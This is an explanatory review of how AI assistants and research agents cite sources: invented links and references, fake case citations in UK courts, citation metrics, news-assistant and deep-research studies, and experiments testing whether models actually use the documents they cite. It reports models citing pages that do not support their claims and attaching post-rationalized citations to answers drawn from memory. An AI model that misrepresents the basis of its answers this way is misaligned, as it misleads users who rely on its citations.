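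These are large improvements, though the paper's summary figure of "under 1%" is a little generous. A separate breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely hallucinated and another 0.6% as dead, but it covers every address the model proposed and may include some that the model later dropped. More importantly, the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified addresses from the earlier run in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same proportion holds here, the final answers contained another one or two dead links per hundred.

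A model also has to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary trial, the small model GPT-5 nano called urlhealth as instructed but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented addresses remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live. A developer could avoid this by having ordinary software delete flagged links instead of leaving the decision to the model.

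A model that replaces a dead link with a live one may cite a real page that does not support the claim.

### Invented references in published papers

Many invented references end up in documents that people sign and publish. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of mostly peer-reviewed articles in medicine and biology.

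The researchers searched for the title of each reference in two large databases of academic work, which settled 95.1% of cases. Next they removed items that were not academic references, corrected titles that their software had misread, and looked up the remainder in Google Scholar. Some references still had no match, but that doesn't prove they were invented, because authors misspelled titles and cited obscure reports long before ChatGPT. The researchers therefore measured the share without a match before language models came into wide use and attributed any later increase to language models, without labeling individual references as invented.

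The unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Extending the trend from August to the end of the year gives a projection of 146,932 invented references from 2025 alone across the four collections, a figure less certain than its precision suggests. The method also assumes that nothing else raised the unmatched share after 2022. The best support for that assumption is that the excess was larger in arXiv fields and individual papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use.

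Most of the increase came from papers with a few invented references among many real ones, and existing checks caught few of the invented ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also found that 85.3% of the unmatched references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints remained in the published journal versions.

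Sakai and colleagues examined a smaller set, all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software compared the titles of references with several databases and flagged 2,950 papers. A person then searched for the flagged references in each paper, stopping if one proved false. They found 20 papers with at least one false reference in 2024 and 275 in 2025, an increase from 0.28% to 2.59% of all papers. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, the figure was 3.7%.

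The software considered only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, so it would have missed invented books and journal articles. But the researchers also counted a reference as false if it resembled a real paper but had at least two key details wrong, such as the authors and the venue, so some of the false references could be badly garbled references to real work.

Neither study shows whether the author's AI tool had searched for anything. An invented citation can look the same in a bibliography whether it came from a chatbot without web access or a deep research agent. Zhao and colleagues note that the steep rise began about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, and suggest that AI search and research assistants may explain the delay. They offer no direct evidence, and the delay could equally reflect authors gradually becoming less careful. Settling the question would require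 matching records of what the tools did, like those in the donated conversations, to the resulting papers.

The spread of these references creates a new problem for systems that search. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles in Google Scholar that match no real publication but appear there because other papers cite them. An assistant that searches such a catalogue could retrieve an entry for a paper that nobody wrote and cite it faithfully. A closed design would not prevent that, since the entry was among the search results. The same problem affects the audit, because its last step accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. An invented reference that enough authors had copied would have passed.

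### The Crown Prosecution Service and *R v J*

Lawyers have also been caught citing sources that do not exist. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of British cases reached 100 in late October 2026, counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Two of the most awkward incidents that year involved the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public body that prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales.

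In July, CPS lawyers were found to have cited two fake cases in written submissions to the High Court, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026). The CPS admitted that AI had produced them. The errors came to light before the hearing, so they did not affect the court's decision.

The autumn incident is less clear-cut. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a challenge to the CPS's decision to continue prosecuting a child. A senior prosecutor had compiled the written record of that decision, which referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, that does not exist. In a witness statement dated 15 October, shortly before the hearing, the prosecutor called the citation an error and said the intended reference was *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision.

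The child's lawyers also disputed the correction. They argued that *R v JTB*, the real case the CPS had cited in place of the invented source, did not contain the legal principles in the written record either, and that those principles were wrong in law and contrary to the CPS's own guidance.

The judges called the attempt to explain the citation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because the question was whether the principles themselves were wrong, wherever the prosecutor had found them. The child's lawyer accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial. The judges rejected the criticisms of the others and dismissed the challenge.

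Rose notes that the court did not explain how *R v J* got into the record. AI may be the source, given what happened in July, but a tired prosecutor could also misremember a name and a date. The false citation looks the same in either case, which makes it hard to count AI errors from court documents.

The written record is a genuine CPS document, so an AI assistant with access to the CPS's files could cite it accurately and still repeat its reliance on *R v J*.

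## How often does a real source fail to support the claim it is cited for?

The dispute over *R v JTB* was about citation support, meaning whether the cited document backs the claim attached to it. A citation supports a claim if a reader who had only the cited passage would accept the claim.

This test does not measure whether the claim is true. Minutes that contain a mistake can support a false statement, and accurate minutes of a 3 March meeting would not support a true statement about a decision made later by phone.

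A sentence often contains several facts, and a passage may support only some of them. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, the judging model splits each claim into facts and checks whether the supplied sources directly support each one. One of the paper's examples is the claim that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. A source that gives only the launch date supports half of the claim. Two sources, one for each fact, together support the whole claim.

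Researchers also differ over how much the reader may infer. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) counts "the vaccine was highly effective in trials" as supported if the document reports an efficacy above 90%. A stricter judge might object that "highly effective" is the writer's own judgment of that number. The Vendor B answer is unsupported under either standard.

### Recall and precision

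The two standard measures are citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are fully supported by their citations. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose the company assistant writes eight statements about Vendor B, with ten citations. Five statements have one citation each, and each cited passage backs its statement. The sixth combines the date of the meeting with the price, and cites both the minutes and the email, which back it together. The seventh has one citation, to a passage that doesn't support it. The eighth has two citations, and both fail. Six statements therefore have full backing, and seven citations help to provide it:

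$$\text{recall} = \frac{6}{8} = 75\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{7}{10} = 70\%$$

If the assistant deleted the three bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 75% because two statements would still lack support. The scores also depend on how the citations are checked. A judge who looked at each citation on its own would reject both citations on the sixth statement, although together they support it. Recall would fall to 62.5% and precision to 50%.

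Papers use these names loosely. The judge's instructions for "citation precision" in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accept a passage if it supports some key points of the statement, which is closer to a test of relevance. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, use two other names. Write *C*ᵢⱼ = 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and *S*ᵢⱼ = 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*, with 0 otherwise. Then

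$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}}$$

Accuracy is a form of precision that judges each source separately. Thoroughness is the share of possible supporting citations that the answer includes, which is different from recall. In the paper's illustration, four of seven citations are accurate (57%), and the answer includes four of the ten supporting citations it could have drawn from its listed sources (40%). An answer can properly support every statement and still score low on thoroughness, because it doesn't need to cite every page that supports each statement.

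### How the claim and the source come apart

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a large test of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), contains dozens of real mismatches between claims and the sources cited for them.

Often the cited page is on the right topic but does not contain the claim. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked how Donald Trump had calculated US tariffs, Gemini wrote that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. A relevance check would accept this citation. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses such a check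 as its first step, accepting any real, on-topic citation even if the claim distorts the source. A later step checks for distortion.

Other answers drop a qualification. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. The sentence would have been fine with "according to Vondra" in front.

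An answer can also get the order of events wrong. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began earlier, while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who checked the answer considered the error materially unfair to the police.

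A source may also be too old to support the claim. Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A judge who only compared the answer's wording with the article's might well mark the claim as supported. The same error could occur in a company archive that holds both last year's policy and this year's.

Some answers, like the one about Vendor B, merge two documents into a claim that appears in neither. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, saw assistants combine articles from different dates into a misleading sequence of events. Copilot likewise combined Elon Musk's resignation as an adviser to Trump with the controversy over an alleged Nazi salute, implying that the controversy had caused the resignation.

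The example closest to hallucinated continuity came from Georgia. The broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website and answered that, according to GPB, he had not. The Vendor B assistant made a similar error when it reported an approval that was not in the record.

### News assistants

For the EBU and BBC test, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. One criterion was whether the sources an assistant provided supported its claims.

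They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The category also includes answers without any source, so these percentages don't measure how often a cited source fails to support a claim. About 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page.

The wording of the questions may also have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini often credited the broadcaster in its text ("according to CBC News") but linked to another site or to nothing. Journalists noted unverifiable or incorrect credits of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU and BBC suspect that the request may have triggered this behavior, and few ordinary users would phrase a question that way.

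These rates are also measured per answer, whereas precision is measured per citation. If each citation had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, an answer with six citations would contain at least one failure 26% of the time. A modest error rate per citation can therefore produce a much higher rate per answer, although in this study a problem counted only if a journalist considered it significant.

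Direct quotations are easier to check, because the words either appear in the source or they don't. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, and the rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. In an answer about a Birmingham refuse collectors' strike, Perplexity attributed a statement to the city council that the BBC could not find in the cited article or anywhere else.

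There are signs of improvement since an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025. The German broadcaster DW reported that almost a fifth of the answers citing BBC content in that test introduced factual errors. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's answers with significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The comparison is rough because it uses 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second, and the first round used paid versions of several assistants.

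The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model before the study came out, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

### Deep research agents

Tests of deep research agents cover more recent models. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same kind of search agent and had them write reports with citations. Software split each report into sentences, matched them to their citations and fetched the cited pages, checking whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the topic of the sentence and, separately, whether it backed the facts in it. The table shows the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

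| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page backed the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
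| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all the citations led to a working page about the right subject, but for most of these models the page supported the cited facts only about half the time. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Claude Opus 4.5. The three open models in the test scored between 24% and 51%, and each produced a usable report with citations for fewer than half of the questions.

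Several features of the method probably make the scores too low. When a citation stood at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been intended to cover. The software judged each pair of sentence and page separately, so a sentence that needed two sources could fail twice, like the sixth statement about Vendor B. The judge also had to fail a citation whenever its support was uncertain. The judge of relevance read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the judge of facts had the same limit, it would have counted any support further down the page as missing.

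The paper describes 130 questions, but each model may also have answered only 30 of them. The reported success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are multiples of one-thirtieth that 130 questions could not produce. The gap between relevance and support is so wide that better measurement would probably still find it, but the exact percentages and the ranking are less reliable.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the limit on the agent's tool calls. The cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims with a limit of two calls, 45.9% with ten, and 16.7% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell less, from 80.0% with two calls to 57.9% with 150. The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic throughout.

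The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, suggesting that a model with more pages in its context mixes up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but agents that search more may also write more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. The samples were probably small here as well, since the percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 would fit a few dozen citations under most of the limits.

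*DeepTRACE*, by contrast, found that GPT-5's citations were more accurate when it did more research. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research products through their ordinary websites. GPT-5's deep research mode had a citation accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. The other deep research modes scored 72.3% (You.com), 62.1% (Copilot) and 58.0% (Perplexity). For Gemini, the paper gives 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. The two studies could both be right, because a company's deep research mode differs from its quick search in more than the number of searches. Together, though, they are evidence against a simple rule that more searching makes citations worse.

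Some of the *DeepTRACE* figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research mode made about six citations per answer, and 58% of them were accurate. Yet 97.5% of the mode's relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. If both figures are correct, most of the accurate citations seem to have been attached to statements the study classed as irrelevant.

In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems, including a version of ChatGPT Deep Research that runs on GPT-6. Their evidence score doesn't measure how often a real source fails to support its claim, because it combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the report. They also checked cited pages only for claims that could affect their judgment of the report.

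None of these studies tested the specialised research tools sold to lawyers and doctors, and Onweller and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that search a company's own documents. The results may not apply to either. A private archive has fewer pages for a system to confuse, but its documents may be more alike, such as the minutes of successive meetings about one vendor.

### How far the judges agree

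The journalists in the news study read the sources themselves, but the studies of research agents involve too many citations for that. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 judgments of support, so they had a language model make them, GPT-5 by default. To test it, they had two people judge 100 cases and found a correlation of 0.62 between the model's labels and the people's. If the people and the model had each called half of the cases supported, a correlation of 0.62 would mean that they agreed on 81 of the 100.

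The judge may also have been biased. GPT-5 was judging the output of products built on GPT-5, and one of those products ranked first. Onweller and colleagues list model judges' preference for their own output among the known biases. They adjusted their own judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but that review doesn't show how often the final judge was right.

People disagree too. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, asked pairs of graduate students to label 50 sentences from AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. The students could choose among six labels, such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations". The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

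$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two students in each pair reached a kappa of 0.71. A third person settled their disagreements, and the model judge matched the settled labels in 76% of cases, for a kappa of 0.62. The model therefore agreed with people somewhat less than people agreed with each other. With only 50 sentences, the difference could be due to chance.

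An imperfect judge adds bias as well as noise. If it accepts 90% of good citations but also 20% of bad ones, a system whose citations are 80% good would score 0.9 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 76%, while one whose citations are 40% good would score 0.9 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 48%. The better system would look slightly worse than it is and the worse one would look better, shrinking the gap between them from 40 points to 28.

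How partial support is counted can affect the result even more than the choice of judge. *SurveyGraph* (2026) presents a system that writes academic surveys and reports a check of 24 of its sentences against the single source each one cited. Fifteen were supported, seven were partly supported and two were unsupported, so the support rate is 62.5% if only full support counts and 91.7% if partial support counts too. The paper favors the 80.6% from a larger check of 160 sentences, which also counts partial matches and relies on similar wording instead of human judgment.

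The Vendor B answer shows why giving credit for partial support is risky. The minutes record the date and the group's discussion of Vendor B, so a lenient judge could call the sentence partly supported. But they don't record an approval, which is the only thing the employee asked about.

### Where the support gets lost

Hirsch and colleagues also looked for where support fails. A deep research system usually divides its work among several agents. One searches, another writes notes on the results, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The researchers ran AI-Q and two other open-source systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 research tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per type of agent from each task. They compared each sentence with the material that agent had received, so they did not count it as an error when an agent faithfully copied an earlier agent's mistake.

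Agents that summarized a single document made the fewest mistakes, with rates of 0.9% in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, the component that summarized all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of its sentences, while the component that extracted snippets from one document at a time had a rate of 3.8%. Copying is easier than summarizing, so the AI-Q comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining documents. Still, the pattern suggests that claims are most likely to lack support when a model combines documents, as the assistant did with the minutes and the email.

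Hirsch and colleagues' "mistakes" include lost citations as well as invented facts. Of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, meaning that its material did not fully support the sentence. In the rest, the material supported the sentence, but the orchestrator left out a citation, gave an incomplete set of citations, or relied on a note that had none.

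A failed citation is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false, because the system may have retrieved a supporting page without citing it. Amani and colleagues also found this in commercial chatbots, where most claims had a basis in the search results, but a notable share matched pages that the assistant had retrieved and not cited. Claims that matched none of the results, and so probably came from parametric knowledge, were often inaccurate.

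## Does the model use the document it cites?

Checking a citation against the cited page cannot detect post-rationalization, in which a model answers from parametric knowledge and then cites a document that seems to match. To learn whether a document contributed to an answer, researchers have to change the document, or something inside the model, and see what happens to the answer and its citation.

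Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document for the question, and the document both supports the claim and causally affected it. They use "claim" to mean the whole proposition, which is often longer than the words next to the citation marker. For example, a model may attach the marker to "Carl Weathers" when the claim is that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.

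In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model has two documents. Document 1 gives the capital as Berlin, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin". If it took the answer from document 1 and cites that document, the citation is faithful. If it already knew the answer and cites document 1 because the document agrees, the citation is correct but post-rationalized. If it already knew the answer and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is post-rationalized and wrong.

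Systems that look for supporting documents only after writing the answer cannot meet the causal condition. Wallat and colleagues therefore tested a model that writes its citations with the documents in its context, which gives it a better chance of meeting the condition.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

The researchers tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically for RAG. It predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, drafts an answer without citations, and then writes a version with them. The researchers gave it 1,444 questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages for each.

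They then took a phrase that the model had cited, appended it to a document that did not contain the claim, and put the altered document into the context. They asked the question again and checked whether the model cited that document for the same phrase. In one case, they added the actor's name "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited the passage along with the two documents it had cited before. A model that placed citations by meaning would not be expected to cite the Nixon passage.

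The researchers planted phrases in random documents, in documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and in documents that it had cited for something else. They excluded cases where the new answer no longer contained the phrase, because there was no citation to compare.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases where the phrase came back | Altered document cited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
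| Random | 936 of 1,344 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 476 of 702 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for other reasons | 525 of 829 | 290 | 55% |

The 57% is the rate at which one model, Command-R+, cited a document after researchers had pasted part of the answer onto the end of it. Ordinary documents don't contain such an addition. People often quote the figure as the share of citations that are unfaithful, and the paper's abstract words it that way, but its conclusion more accurately gives 57% as a share of the insertions. Command-R+ also cited three of its five documents on average, so it could add the altered document without dropping a real source.

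This experiment is good evidence that Command-R+ places some citations by matching words, but only indirect evidence that it answered from memory. The altered document does not support the claim, so citing it is like citing the page about Berlin's nightlife. The model could have read the answer in a genuine source and then also cited the altered document because the words matched.

Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered documents might have become real sources. When the model had cited an altered document, they gave it that document alone, and it produced the phrase again in 14 to 21% of cases. When they gave it the documents it had originally cited, it produced the phrase in 30 to 41% of cases, according to the counts in the paper's chart (the text has 43%). The difference suggests that most of the altered documents did not contain the claim.

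The researchers had expected a much clearer result, with almost no recoveries from the altered documents and many more from the originals. If the model recovers the phrase from a genuine source less than half the time, a failure to recover it proves little about a document. The researchers suggest that the model may have recalled some answers from memory or taken the stray phrase as a hint. The control test did not include a run with no documents, which would have helped separate these explanations.

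*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the altered passage. It also compared each altered context with the same context without the planted words. On questions from the collection that Wallat and colleagues used, the model switched to a relevant but previously uncited passage in 52 of 371 cases (14.0%) with the planted words, and in none without them. The switch rate with the planted words was 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on one based on web pages.

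The rate for random passages was 10.8%, close to the 12% for Command-R+. The 57% figure did not recur, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell why.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead. The altered summary mentions the Joker and now ends with the start of a sentence about who Ledger plays, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. They did not go through the cases by hand to see how often that reading fits.

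They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better at this test than the original model, and one, R-Search, was 3.0 percentage points worse on the web pages. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to work with fixed passages, although they had been trained to search. Still, the result makes sense, because a reward that checks only the final answer doesn't penalize the agent for citing the wrong passage.

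### Changing the fact in the document

Wallat and colleagues proposed another test but did not run it. If someone alters the relevant fact in a cited document, a faithful model should either change its answer or rely on something else. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a similar test in *Cited but Unused*. They looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

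For a question about the Seljuk Empire, the founding date in the passages was changed to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037, the correct year, and cited two of the altered passages. When the passages were changed to date the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was wrong.

In the Qwen family, the share of answers that came from memory rose with model size, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 8.2% at 7 billion and 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, at 15.7%. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. A reader could therefore infer almost nothing about where an answer came from by checking whether it had a citation.

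These rates depend heavily on how far the false date is from the true one. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that ignores an impossible date is arguably behaving well, and Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradictory evidence. In an early version of their test, they changed dates in the text of passages but not in titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

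In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the date from the passages, the date it had learned in training, and a note that the source seemed to be wrong. Such an answer is more useful than one that chooses a single date, but the other five models produced only six of them in total.

Abbas and colleagues also put the questions to Qwen2.5-7B without any documents, and it produced the original number for 220 of the claims. When it was given the altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those 220 cases. This is some of the best evidence that a model usually uses its documents, at least when they contradict what it learned in training.

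However, documents usually agree with what the model learned in training. If the model would have answered "Berlin" from either source alone, removing one does not change the answer, so the test detects nothing. The condition that a document "causally affected" the claim does not settle such a case, and both sources may have contributed to the answer.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found signs that a model's memory and the retrieved documents can work together. They measured activity in the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored knowledge, as two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters wrote citations. This activity was stronger when the cited document supported the claim. The finding is a correlation between activity and support, so it does not prove that either source caused the answer. But it fits poorly with the view that bad citations arise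 simply because memory overrides the documents.

### What happens inside the model when it cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that decide whether to add a citation. Their method, activation patching, copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes.

In one experiment, the model answered each question twice. In the clean run, the context contained a relevant sentence, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the question asked for Uganda's capital. In the corrupted run, an unrelated sentence with the same structure replaced it. The prompt included an instruction to cite the document only if the model had used it. After answering "Kampala", the model could either start a citation with an opening bracket or end the sentence with a full stop.

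A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Write *d* for the logit of the bracket minus the logit of the full stop. The researchers copied the activity of one component from the clean run into the corrupted run and calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

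Suppose *d* is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and rises to 1 after the patch. The score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so this component restored half the difference. A component with no effect scores 0. The researchers also patched in the other direction, copying corrupted activity into the clean run to see which components the model needed in order to cite.

Researchers found no single component that controls citation. Many components each contributed a little, and disrupting a citation was much easier than producing one. Corrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, while restoring any one head typically recovered only 10 to 30%.

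The process seems to begin with a name that appears in both the document and the question. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries the result to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activity at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. This activity seems to mark the name as one the document has mentioned.

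If the model cited the document because the answer came from it, the model's internal representation of "Kampala" should have been central to the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss report that this representation was not among the strongest influences. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite through a shortcut that runs in parallel with producing the answer. The evidence is suggestive at best. The paper also describes late layers combining the signals for a citation at the last words of the answer, which seems at odds with the claim that the answer mattered little. The researchers did not trace how the model produced "Kampala", so they cannot say how far the two processes overlap.

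The test material may also have favoured the shortcut. If the unrelated sentence gives the capital of another country, the model can tell a useful document from a useless one by the country's name alone. A harder test would use a sentence about Uganda that does not mention its capital. Similarly, the minutes of 3 March name Vendor B but do not record an approval, so a model that cites whenever the names match would cite them anyway.

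van Dort and Heuss then tried to change the model's behaviour by turning the components they had found up or down. Multiplying the output of some of them by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations in the cases they tried. Multiplying others by 0.6 removed nine of 13 spurious citations, with a small loss of accuracy in the answers. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable rate.

Across the full set of questions, turning the components up produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones, and turning them down reduced both. The components therefore seem to control how much the model cites more than they detect whether it used a document. On 6,808 harder questions with several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, so nearly all the answers still failed this strict standard.

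### Larger and newer models

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. On 200 controversial yes-or-no questions, the model was right 26% of the time. With about nine documents per question, guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The test is somewhat harsh because removing one of nine documents may barely change the answer, in which case tiny differences determine which one ranks first. Naming an influential document on request is also a different task from citing a source for a sentence.

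In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested what leads GPT-5.4 to cite a page. They took 113 pairs of web pages that the model had found in the same search and that appeared to support the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair both as plain paragraphs and as structured text with headings, lists or tables, keeping the facts the same. They then asked the model to write its answer again from the stored search results. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average, with no increase in the total number of citations. In 15% of cases, regenerating an answer from identical material changed whether the page was cited at all.

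The rewriting changed some wording as well as layout, so layout may not explain the whole effect. Selvam and Ghosh also stress that they measured visible credit, not what the model relied on. Even so, if a list can get cited when a paragraph with the same facts does not, a page's share of the citations is a poor guide to how much it contributed to the answer.

Some studies of newer models use "faithfulness" to mean that the cited text supports the answer, not that the model used the text. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was good at finding relevant scientific documents but scored only 0.417 for "citation faithfulness" on 47 questions. The team concluded that the model had drawn mostly on what it learned in training, but careless citing could also explain the low score. Amani and colleagues compared chatbots' claims with search results, which also measures support and cannot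 show what the model used.

Outsiders could run the more direct test on commercial models today, because replacing a date in the supplied documents and asking again requires no access to a model's internal activity. The rising rate within the Qwen family suggests that larger models might answer from memory more often, but Abbas and colleagues tested nothing above 14 billion parameters. Their 14-billion-parameter model was the only one that regularly pointed out the conflict, so a stronger model might instead point it out more often.

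### Does it matter if the source supports the claim anyway?

An employee who opens the cited minutes and finds the approval there has little reason to care how the model arrived at its answer. People also remember a fact first and look up a reference afterwards, and the reference is still useful. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if it matches the content of a claim. Such a source remains good if a different model writes the same sentence. Contributive attribution, which the paper defines for training data, concerns what shaped a particular model's output.

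The objection seems right for a single claim that a reader actually checks. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they say that a passage does nothing to confirm an answer it agrees with but did not produce. Minutes that record an approval are evidence of the approval, no matter who finds them or whether they are found before or after the answer is written.

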